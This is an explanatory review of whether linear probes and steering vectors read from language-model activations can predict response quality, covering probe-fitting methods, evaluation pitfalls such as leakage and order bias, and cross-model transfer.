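# Do steering directions and linear probes predict the quality of language model outputs, and does this hold across models?

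## What does it mean for a direction inside a model to predict output quality?

A linear probe is a scoring rule that turns a language model's internal state into a single number. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to that state to change what the model writes. Both are directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found directions that separate true statements from false ones and favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. If a direction also separated good responses from bad ones, a developer could score a response as the model produced it, with almost no extra computation and without paying a person or running a second model to judge it. Whether that works, and whether a result from one model holds for others, depends a good deal on what "quality", "predict" and "across models" mean.

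### From text to a single number

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the usual design. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's list on its own. Neither block replaces the list that came in; each adds its output to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer turns *x* into

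*x* + attention(*x*) + feedforward(*x* + attention(*x*)).

This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is also a list of 4,096 numbers, usually scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the projection of the activation onto the direction. In an example with three entries, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. A probe outputs the projection, sometimes with a constant added.

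Researchers still have to choose which activation to read, since a 300-token response in a 32-layer model produces 9,600 activations, one per token at each layer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) read the activation at the last token of a text, at a layer just below the middle of the model. Averaging over all the tokens instead could give a different answer.

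### The linear representation hypothesis

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a projection means anything, but the linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it might. The hypothesis is that neural networks encode features of their input as directions in activation space. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it in a form useful for scoring, which is that the projection onto the right direction should rise (or fall) steadily as the property becomes more present.

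People use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The strong version holds that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak version that they represent some of them this way. A causal version concerns concepts defined by contrasting pairs such as "king" and "queen", and holds that one can measure such a concept with a probe and change it by adding a steering vector.

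There is evidence that models represent features as directions, but it is piecemeal. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports a single direction for positive and negative sentiment in a range of models, and uses interventions to show that the models use it. It is plausible that such directions are common, because networks consist largely of additions and multiplications by fixed matrices, and these operations do little to distort a feature that lies along a straight line.

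Lee and colleagues list counterexamples in which models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. Projecting onto a single direction cannot put the points on a circle in order. They also describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white stones got 62–75% right, but probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. The model had encoded the information, but the first probes used the wrong definition of the feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for language models of the current design, but that a direction approximates some features well over a useful range.

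That leaves the weak version, that some features are linear, which is very hard to refute. Whenever a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues' remedy is to tie every claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data. By that standard, "quality is a direction" is too general to test. A testable claim would be that, at layer 14 of a particular model, a linear readout predicts which of two answers to a given set of questions a given judge prefers. This can be true of one model and false of another.

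### Three meanings of quality

Of the four parts of such a claim, the feature is the hardest to specify. The simplest kind of quality is a checkable result, such as whether code passes its tests or whether the answer to a school mathematics problem matches the known answer. A second kind is preference, where a person or a model compares responses or grades them overall, by whatever standard that judge uses. A third is a rated attribute, where the judge answers a narrower question, such as how empathetic a reply is.

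These quantities don't always change together, and warmth is the best-known example. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher in five models after they were trained to be warmer. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that warmth was the cause, because training on the same conversations without any warm rewriting did comparable damage. In the same paper, a written instruction to be warm raised Llama-3.1-8B's empathy and mathematics scores but halved its medical reasoning score. Whatever the cause, correctness does not change with tone in any fixed way, so even a direction that measured warmth perfectly would be little help to a developer in judging whether an answer is right.

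Tone affects which response people prefer, but they want different tones at different times. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that pairs four responses in different styles with several requests, each of which suits only one of the responses. In one item, about the term "armed robbery", a terse and very formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A direction that measured formality without error would rank the formal response higher both times, so it would be right once and wrong once, no better than chance.

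Combining several directions improves prediction only to a limited extent. If *u* tracks correctness and *v* tracks formality, then for an activation *h* the weighted sum *a*(*h*·*u*) + *b*(*h*·*v*) equals *h*·(*au* + *bv*), so any fixed mixture of directions is itself one direction. Such a mixture can predict preferences well if the judge's weights for correctness and formality stay about the same from request to request, but it predicts less well when the weights change with the request. However, the model processes the request along with the response, so its activations may already encode how well the two fit. Experiments would need to test this, and if it's true, a probe could measure the fit directly.

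### Reading, predicting and changing

Researchers can make three different claims about a direction for warmth, and evidence for one does not establish the next. They can show that warmth is readable from the model's activations if projecting them onto the direction separates warm texts from cold ones, on examples that weren't used to find it. They can show that the projection predicts judged quality if it agrees with verdicts on which responses are better. To show that the direction changes the output, they have to add it to the activations while the model writes and compare the result with what the model writes without it.

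Adding a direction to an activation always raises the activation's projection onto that direction, so the increase is not evidence that the text got warmer. For example, adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the activation (2, −1, 0.5) gives (3.2, 0.6, 0.5), which raises the projection from 0.4 to 2.4. Adding twice a random direction of the same length would raise the projection onto that random direction by the same amount. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish the formation of a representation, which probes can test, from its use by the rest of the network, which requires an intervention to test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also warns that an accurate probe may show only that a concept is decodable.

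A direction can also predict quality for the wrong reason. Sadeghi and Becker point out that it may reflect variation that merely accompanies the concept. For example, if a judge tended to favour long answers, a direction that tracked length would predict the judge's scores, but steering along it might lengthen answers without improving them.

There is also a mathematical reason for caution, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out in detail. A steering vector is a displacement added to an activation, whereas a probe is a rule for turning an activation into a number. They look interchangeable because software stores both as lists of equal length. But if we double the first entry of every activation and adjust the rest of the network so that its outputs stay the same, the steering vector's first entry must double to have the same effect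 as before, while the probe's must halve to give the same reading.

### Measuring a prediction

Suppose a model writes four responses to one request, and a judge scores each out of ten.

| Response | Projection | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 6 |
| B | 0.4 | 7 |
| C | 0.9 | 8 |
| D | −0.3 | 3 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response the judge prefers also has the higher projection. Guessing gives 50%. Four responses make six pairs, and the probe gets A–B and A–C wrong and the other four right, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%.

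Best-of-*n* selection generates *n* responses and uses the probe to keep the one with the highest projection. Here that is A, which scored 6. The four scores average 6, so a random pick would do just as well in expectation, and the best response scored 8. The probe is comfortably better than chance on pairs but no better than chance as a selector here, because both of its mistakes are at the top of the ranking and selection depends only on which response ranks first.

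Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The high ordinary (Pearson) correlation in the table, about 0.73, comes mostly from D, a poor response with a very low projection. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is 0.4.

AUROC needs a yes-or-no label instead of a score. It is the chance that a random positive example has a higher projection than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If a score of 6 or more counts as good, then A, B and C are positive, D is negative, and the AUROC is a perfect 1.0. Raising the cut-off to 7 leaves only B and C positive. Both have higher projections than D but lower projections than A, so the AUROC drops to 0.5 even though the probe and the responses are the same.

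The choice of examples matters as much. Without D, pairwise accuracy falls from 67% to 33%. A probe can score well because the test contains many obviously bad responses, yet fail to rank the decent ones that a developer has to choose between. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the same problem affects reward models, which are trained to score responses. Their accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead when the responses in use differ from those in the benchmark. Picking the best of several responses is also harder in practice than comparing two. Among the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the highest accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% at picking the right response out of four, where guessing gives 25%.

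The comparisons so far are between responses to a single request, so adding 5 to every projection in the table changes neither pairwise accuracy nor the best-of-four choice. But if a developer pools responses to many requests and keeps the top 30%, adding 5 to the score of every response to one request can fill the selection with that request's responses, good and bad. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that reward models with identical rankings within each request can select sets of different quality from such a pool. The same problem applies to probes, because an activation carries information about the request as well as the response. A correlation over pooled responses may therefore partly reflect which requests tend to get good answers, and results on pooled data are not comparable with results on pairs that share a request.

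### Four meanings of "across models"

To test whether a result holds in other models, a researcher can repeat the method in each one. For example, she can run the same warm and cold texts through Llama and Gemma, a model family from Google, and find a new direction in each, called a refitted direction. If both directions predict the judge's choices, the method generalises, although the two lists of numbers may be unrelated.

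She can also reuse a direction in a fine-tuned version of the same model. For example, if a company takes a model for which she already has a direction and trains it further on customer-service conversations, she can apply the old direction to the new version unchanged. This can work because the activations have the same number of entries and started out with the same meaning, but it fails if the extra training has changed that meaning too much.

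A direction from one model cannot be applied directly to an unrelated model. A direction with 4,096 entries cannot be projected onto activations with 3,840, and even if the lengths matched, the entries would not correspond. Sadeghi and Becker therefore run neutral text through both models, fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other, and use it to convert the original direction into a "carried direction" for the second model. If a warmth direction from Llama still separates warm from cold replies after its transfer into Gemma, the similarity between the models goes beyond the same method working in both, because the map was fitted without any examples of warmth.

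Finally, a direction found in one model can be used to score text written by another. For example, someone can paste a commercial chatbot's answer into Llama and score it with a direction found in Llama. Llama is then the reader model and the chatbot is the writer model. The scoring uses only the reader's activations, so it can be done even when a company offers the writer only through a website. If the scores predict quality, the reader's direction works on another model's text, but this is not evidence that the writer has a similar direction.

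## How is such a direction found and checked?

To find a direction, a researcher collects examples that differ in some property, runs them through the model and records one activation for each. She fits a direction to most of these activations and tests it on the rest. Every step involves a choice, and researchers who choose differently can get unrelated directions for what they all call "correctness" or "warmth".

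### Contrasting examples

Some researchers start from texts that already have labels. Sadeghi and Becker used 5,882 true and false answers to 817 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark to find a direction for truthfulness. They used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, to find one for sentiment. Others take the labels from the model's own performance. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to a small Qwen model from Alibaba and labelled each one by whether the model's first attempt passed the tests. A researcher can also instruct a model to write contrasting texts.

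A direction's effects can depend more on the contrast used to build it than on the property it is named after. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions for risk-taking in nine ways, added each one to the activations of four models, and measured the models' answers to personality questionnaires and their choices in two gambling games. Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving people shifted the questionnaire answers clearly more than random directions did in 31 of 40 tests, but shifted the choices in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own riskier and safer choices shifted the choices in all 16 tests and had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. By analogy, a direction built from descriptions of good answers may differ a lot from one built from answers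 that a judge preferred.

### Which token to read

Di Cicco applies a probe to the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For each request, the probe predicts whether the code will pass, with an AUROC of 0.881. It can't choose between responses to the same request, because they all share the same activation at that token and so get the same score.

Comparing responses requires reading the activations of the response itself, and hundreds of them can be turned into one score in several ways. Sadeghi and Becker compared using the last token with two alternatives. The first was to score every token and keep the highest projection. This did worse on both truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. They had fitted the direction used for this on last tokens only, so the result mainly shows that a direction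 fitted at one position works less well at others. The second was to average the activations over the text and refit the direction on the averages. This lowered AUROC on truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016. It raised AUROC on sentiment by about as much, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm on sentiment because a review expresses its sentiment throughout.

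Another option is to put the text inside a judging prompt and read the activation at the end of that prompt. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 post, puts each sentence in a prompt that asks the model to consider how happy the scenario is and ends with "The amount of happiness in the scenario is". The model's next word would be its rating, so the last activation should encode that rating in some form. The post calls this step crucial for separating pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones. The method requires an extra run of the model for each text, and the score depends on the wording of the prompt.

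### Which layer to read

Probes work less well on very early layers. When Sadeghi and Becker probed their models an eighth of the way through the layers, AUROC for truthfulness was between 0.82 and 0.89. From three-eighths of the way onward, it stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, so the exact layer made little difference beyond that point.

Probes are commonly trained on the residual stream after the last layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested this default in nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They trained probes for 24 text classification tasks at eight points inside every layer. The best point was nearly always a normalisation step that rescales the residual stream just before the feed-forward block, usually between 50% and 70% of the way through the model. Probing the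 output of that step at 60% depth in every model raised average accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the default, which was 86% of the gain from picking the best layer and point separately for each model. Probing the ordinary residual stream at 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, so the choice of layer alone explains little of the improvement. Normalisation may help partly because it divides each activation vector by roughly its own size, which a linear probe can't do.

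The 86% figure is probably slightly too high, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the 60% rule after seeing the results on these same tasks. The tasks also involve classifying texts, and the best place to read the quality of a response could be different.

Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates its measured score. Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.85, and each measured value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest-scoring layer would then score about 0.89 on average, although it is no better than the others. In practice, errors in neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, so the bias is smaller, but it is always upward.

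Di Cicco avoids this with nested cross-validation. He sets aside 20% of the tasks, divides the rest into five parts, and chooses the layer by repeatedly training on four parts and scoring on the other. He then scores the chosen probe once on the tasks he set aside. He repeats the whole procedure for 50 random splits. He tried eight upper layers, and layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits. The 0.881 is therefore the average performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

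### Fitting the direction

The simplest method is the mean difference. If *μ*₁ is the average activation of the examples with the property, and *μ*₀ the average of those without it, then

*d* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀.

Logistic regression models the probability of the label. It assumes that an example with activation *h* has the property with probability

*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))),

and an algorithm searches for the direction *w* and the offset *b* that make the observed labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large entries in *w*.

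If a judge has compared two responses, A and B, the researcher can apply logistic regression to the difference between their activations:

*p*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·(*h*_A − *h*_B))).

The offset cancels here, as does anything the shared request adds equally to both activations, so recognising easy requests does not improve the fit.

The Fisher discriminant goes back to the mean difference and corrects it for noise. It needs the within-class covariance *S*, a square table with one row and one column for each entry of the activation. The diagonal holds the variance of each entry among examples of the same class, and the other cells record how pairs of entries vary together. The direction is

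*w* = *S*⁻¹*d*,

and it maximises (*w*·*d*)² / (*w*ᵀ*Sw*), which is the squared gap between the two class averages divided by the variance within a class, both measured along *w*.

Sadeghi and Becker connect the two with a family of directions,

*w* = (*S* + *kI*)⁻¹*d*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, so that *k* is added to every variance on the diagonal. Setting *k* = 0 gives the Fisher discriminant. As *k* grows, the differences between the variances matter less and less, and *w* turns towards the mean difference.

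### Why ignoring noise costs accuracy

In a simple example, activations have two entries, the mean difference *d* is (2, 1), and the covariance *S* has 4 and 0.25 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The class averages are 2 apart on the first entry, but the standard deviation there is also 2, so the classes overlap heavily. On the second entry the averages are only 1 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.5. The second entry therefore separates the classes better, with a gap of two standard deviations rather than one.

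If both classes follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with this covariance, the difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example is also normal. Its mean is *w*·*d* and its variance is 2*w*ᵀ*Sw*. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero,

AUROC = Φ(*w*·*d* / √(2*w*ᵀ*Sw*)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Rescaling *w* doesn't change the AUROC, so the table scales each direction to give the same gap between the class averages.

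| *k* | Direction | Gap between averages | Variance within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (mean difference) | (2, 1) | 5 | 16.25 | 0.81 |
| 2.125 | (1.52, 1.96) | 5 | 10.20 | 0.87 |
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.5, 4) | 5 | 5.00 | 0.94 |

The mean difference puts twice as much weight on the first entry as on the second because the raw gap there is twice as large, so it picks up most of that entry's noise. Dropping the first entry would raise the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.92. The Fisher discriminant does slightly better than that because it keeps a little of the first entry. The middle row sets *k* to the average of the two variances, (4 + 0.25) / 2, and recovers part of the AUROC that the mean difference loses relative to the Fisher discriminant.

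In this example *k* = 0 is best because *S* is known exactly, but with real activations the researcher has to estimate it. For Llama-3.1-8B, *S* has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and Sadeghi and Becker had 2,944 answers to estimate it from for truthfulness. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the examples in each class don't vary at all along some directions. With *k* close to zero, the formula gives those directions heavy weight, as if they had no noise, although new examples will vary along them. Adding *k* reduces that weight.

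For reading a property, as opposed to steering with it, their best results came with *k* at about one to three times the average variance. Held-out AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in that range, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Setting *k* relative to the average variance makes sense because the scale of activations differs so much between models. The average variance was about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma.

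Logistic regression also adjusts for noise. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance and there is plenty of data, it finds the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. With little data, it needs its penalty for much the same reason that the discriminant needs *k*. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probes a model for ten emotions, and its results indicate roughly how much the adjustment helps. Assigning each text to the emotion with the nearest average activation was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a penalised logistic regression. The same kind of probe reached only 58.7% when trained on 80 examples per emotion instead of 320.

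### Persona vectors

Despite this weakness, a widely used method from Chen and colleagues (2025) relies on the mean difference to produce a "persona vector", which is a direction for a character trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language and is otherwise automatic.

To find a direction for a trait such as empathy, researchers have a language model write pairs of standing instructions, a positive one for empathetic replies and a negative one for the opposite, along with questions likely to bring out the difference. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five such pairs with Llama-3.2-3B, which answered each question under each instruction, giving 400 responses in all. A judge model then graded every response from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers kept responses to positive instructions that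 scored above 50 and responses to negative instructions that scored below 50, which removed cases where the model did not follow its instruction. *Persona Matters* (2026) also discarded responses that the judge rated incoherent.

For each remaining response, the researchers average the activations over all its tokens. They then average over the positive responses and over the negative ones, and subtract. This gives one direction per layer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) filters whole pairs instead, so that a question counts only if both of its responses pass:

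*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*P*ᵢ − *N*ᵢ),

where *P*ᵢ and *N*ᵢ are the average activations of the positive and negative responses in pair *i*, and *n* is the number of pairs that remain. Filtering by pair has an advantage. If a model refuses to be cold on medical questions, say, filtering single responses leaves medical questions in the positive average but not in the negative one, and the "empathy" direction will then partly be a direction for medicine.

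The direction also depends on how the judge interprets the trait, because the judge selects the examples. If the instruction is still in the context when the researchers record the activations, the direction may partly encode having received that instruction. That part would not help score ordinary responses, which a model writes without that instruction.

### An early comparison of methods

The 2023 post on the utility dataset compared several ways of finding a direction in Llama-2-7b-chat. The dataset contains pairs of sentences, one of which describes a more pleasant situation than the other. In one pair, someone forgets a protective mask when visiting a pet store in one sentence and, less pleasantly, a nursing home in the other. A direction passed the test on a pair if the difference between the two sentences' activations projected positively onto it when the first sentence was the more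 pleasant one, and negatively otherwise.

Logistic regression on the differences, trained on roughly 6,850 labelled pairs, got about 83% of pairs right. Subtracting the activation for the word "Hate" from the activation for "Love", each inside the judging prompt, got about 78% with no training pairs. Random directions got about 60%. They beat 50% partly because every direction was oriented to point towards the more pleasant sentences, so a random direction that would have scored 40% scored 60%. The baseline for the "love minus hate" direction is therefore about 60% rather than 50%, which makes its advantage about 18 points.

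The figures come from a single three-year-old model, so they don't show how well current models would do. The post also includes a test that is more relevant today, in which each direction was removed from the activations and a new classifier was trained on what was left. Removing the logistic regression direction made no visible difference. The activations therefore carried the same information along other directions, and an accurate probe had found only one of them.

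### Held-out data

A probe's accuracy on the examples used to fit it means very little. When activations have more entries than there are examples, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Di Cicco, for example, had 444 tasks and activations with 2,560 entries.

Splitting examples at random into training and test data can overstate a probe's accuracy when several examples share a prompt. Suppose a model answers each question ten times, getting nine answers right on half the questions and one right on the rest. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can identify the question from the activation and predict its usual outcome. It would be right 90% of the time without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Sadeghi and Becker therefore put all the answers to a question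 on the same side of the split. Di Cicco has only one attempt per task, so this problem does not arise.

### Baselines and controls

Testing random directions shows what result the same data and scoring rule would give by chance. This comparison also matters for steering, because a large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes. Kocielnik and colleagues steered each model along eight random directions at matched strength. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random directions' average effect.

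A researcher can check for leaks by shuffling the training labels, refitting the probe and scoring it against the true test labels. Accuracy should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the split or the scoring. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten emotions.

A more selective shuffle can show what kind of information a probe uses. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains a probe to predict how many tokens remain in a response. Shuffling the targets within each response keeps information about the response's length but destroys information about position. The probe trained on shuffled targets was off by 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real probe and 70.2 for always guessing the median. Nearly all of the real probe's advantage over guessing the median therefore came from tracking position in the response.

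Shuffling labels can't detect a confound. If longer prompts are harder, a probe that measures only length will easily beat one trained on shuffled labels. Di Cicco fitted a classifier to prompt length alone and got an AUROC of 0.657. When he removed the part of each activation entry predicted by a linear fit on length, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the result.

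A stronger baseline than length uses the words themselves. The usual choice is TF-IDF, which counts the words or short strings in a text and gives less weight to those that occur in most texts. In the emotion study, guessing would be right 10% of the time, a classifier using these weighted counts was right 54.6% of the time, and the best probe was right 63.6% of the time. Using the model's activations therefore improved on word counts by only 9 points.

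A probe for correctness can have no advantage over a classifier that sees only the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a probe for whether the model would answer correctly. It beat the best classifier on prompt features by only 2.4 percentage points, while accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between data splits. On questions about obscure subjects, the probe did slightly worse than the baseline. In the same study, a probe for whether a model would refuse or make up an answer beat word counts by 7.4 points. Di Cicco did not run a text-only baseline, so some of his 0.842 may reflect the programming task's topic or apparent difficulty, which a classifier could get from the problem statement alone.

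Comparing a probe with a text baseline is informative only if the baseline is good. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports 96.8% accuracy for its probe and 37.1% for a text baseline, but the same probe trained on shuffled labels reached 49.9%. The text baseline probably failed to learn anything, since it did worse than the probe trained on shuffled labels, so the original probe's wide lead over it is weak evidence.

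In a harder test, *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes Llama-3.1-8B for the capabilities a query calls for, using 220 queries written so that their wording suggests the wrong answer. The probes got all three parts of the label right for 60.5% of these queries. Classifiers based on single words, short word sequences or sentence embeddings (summaries of a text's meaning from a separate model) did so for 35.9% to 38.6%.

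## Can a probe tell which response people or judges prefer?

A linear probe predicts human preferences slightly better than chance. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested one on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Each item contains two conversations with an assistant that differ only in the final reply, and records which reply a person chose.

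Kirin ran both conversations through Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that applies the same 48 layers four times to each token. Kirin averaged the activations after the fourth pass over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, then fitted a logistic regression to the difference between the two averages. After training on 32,000 pairs, the probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 other pairs (95% confidence interval 60.5% to 62.6%). Always choosing the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, and a classifier that used length and the overall size of the activations was right 52.9% of the time. The probe therefore uses more than these simple cues, although it may still rely on length in more complicated ways.

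Noise in the labels also limits a probe's score. Preference labels have no fixed standard, unlike unit test results and, to a lesser extent, essay grades. If one label in four went against what most people would choose, a probe that predicted the majority's choice perfectly would score only 75%.

A second probe labelled each reply on its own as chosen or rejected, and was right 54.9% of the time. When Kirin used the same probe's scores to compare the two replies in each pair, it picked the chosen one 60.8% of the time. Part of this gain is expected because a comparison uses two scores instead of one. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, 54.9% accuracy on single replies would become about 57% on pairs. The rest of the gain probably comes from the shared conversation, which shifts both scores in a pair by a similar amount and so affects the comparison less.

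Preference might also depend on comparing two replies in a way that separate scores can't capture. A linear probe can't test this, because its output for a pair, *w*·(*h*_A − *h*_B), is always the difference between two separate scores, *w*·*h*_A and *w*·*h*_B. Kirin therefore trained two small nonlinear networks. One scored each reply separately and reached 64.9%, while the other saw both replies at once and reached 65.6%. The interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which counted as unresolved under a rule fixed in advance. In two further comparisons, the network that saw both replies had no lead. This helps with best-of-*n* selection, because scoring 16 responses separately takes 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons.

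The nonlinear network that scored replies separately beat a linear probe on the same inputs by 2.3 points. A single direction therefore captures most, but not all, of the information about preference that either method could find in Ouro.

### How 95.2% became 64.7%

The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% for a larger nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe, but a corrected test did not reproduce either figure.

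The evaluator takes two replies in order and outputs a score *s*, which is positive if it favours the first. This score has a part that depends on the content of the replies and a part that depends on their order:

content = ½[*s*(A, B) − *s*(B, A)], order = ½[*s*(A, B) + *s*(B, A)].

The order part averaged +1.26, so the evaluator was strongly biased towards whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. If the content part for a pair is −0.8, the evaluator favours the wrong reply on content, but adding 1.26 gives 0.46, and the test counts the pair as correct.

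When Kirin reran the evaluator on all 8,552 test pairs, its accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Using only the part of the score that depends on the replies' content, accuracy was 64.7%. The first version had checked for order effects and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores before and after swapping the replies. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so this check couldn't detect a constant bias toward the first reply.

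The order bias also distorted the accuracy measured during training. Accuracy on content alone rose gently from 63.7% to 65.3% over five passes through the training data. Apparent accuracy jumped to 95.2% after the second pass and fell to 62.4% by the fifth because the order bias grew and then disappeared. The first version wrongly attributed the peak to a lucky learning-rate schedule.

The linear probe's 84.5% accuracy came from leakage between training and test data. Each pair supplied two examples, the difference *d* and its negative −*d*, with opposite labels, and a random split often put one in each set. A linear probe with no offset that classifies *d* correctly also classifies −*d* correctly, so the test largely repeated the training examples. Keeping both examples on the same side of the split lowered accuracy to about 61%.

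A similar leak lowered the accuracy of the first version's single-reply probe to 21.75%, which is below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the training data contained the other reply in the pair, with the same conversation and the opposite label. For these test replies, the probe predicted the label from training, which was always wrong. The first version presented this result as evidence that preference is purely comparative.

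The second version of the paper corrected for leakage but understated the probe's accuracy. It cut long conversations off after 384 tokens, which often removed the final replies, the only part that differed within a pair. This left 649 of the 8,000 test pairs with identical inputs, and the scoring rule counted them all as mistakes. Giving those ties half credit raised the probe's accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. Kirin has also withdrawn a claim that the evaluator beat trained reward models, whose accuracy the first version gave as 72–75%.

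### Reading a rating before the model writes it

Kirin's probes use activations from the conversation alone. A probe might do better if the reader model is first told to judge the response, as in the 2023 experiment on pleasant sentences. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues put each response into a prompt with instructions to give a verdict, and trained probes on the activation at the position where the verdict would begin.

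The researchers wanted an alternative to written ratings because these are inconsistent and often tied. When twelve judge models rated the same responses ten times each, the most consistent models gave their own most common rating 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and equal or higher in 92.6%, so it tied the two responses in over 40% of pairs.

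There are also two ways to get a finer score without training a probe. One is to ask the model whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The other is to ask it for a rating and average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the ratings 7, 8 and 9, the score is 8.0. If it gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 8.2, although it would most often write "8" in both cases.

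Girrbach and colleagues compared these methods on ten sets of response pairs, with preferences from people or GPT-4. The table gives average pairwise accuracy, in percent, for probes trained on preference pairs that GPT-4 labelled.

| Model | Written, 1–5 | Written, 1–10 | Probability of "yes" | Weighted rating | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 80 | 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72 | 74 | 78 | 64 | 78 |
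| Prometheus 7B | 65 | 66 | 7 | 0 | 73 |

The probes beat written ratings by 4 to 7 percentage points when the ratings used a ten-point scale, and by 6 to 8 when they used a five-point scale. The probes also benefit from producing almost no ties, because ties between written ratings were settled by a coin toss. A judge that is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on the rest would score 65% on average, so part of the written ratings' accuracy comes from chance.

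However, for Phi-4 and Qwen3, one of the two untrained methods did as well as the probe. The probe had its clearest advantage with Prometheus, a model trained specifically to write critiques and ratings. Prometheus didn't follow the short prompts that the untrained methods need, but its activations still contained usable information about quality.

The averages are safer to compare than single-benchmark results, because some rows of the published table seem to list the benchmarks in a different order. For example, Phi-4's written ratings on one benchmark appear to score 81% on the five-point scale and 59% on the ten-point scale. Girrbach and colleagues also tried small nonlinear networks and an "orthogonal" probe, which uses several directions at right angles to each other and gives more weight to those with higher scores. They reported no advantage for the orthogonal probe over the linear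 or nonlinear probes, but did not give separate accuracies for the three types.

Probes did less well at matching the grades that people or GPT-4 gave to single responses. For Phi-4, the average correlation with those grades was 0.46 for the probe and 0.59 for written ratings on the ten-point scale; for Qwen3, it was 0.48 and 0.53. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on good-or-bad labels pushes the probe's scores towards the extremes, which would weaken a linear correlation without changing which of two responses scores higher.

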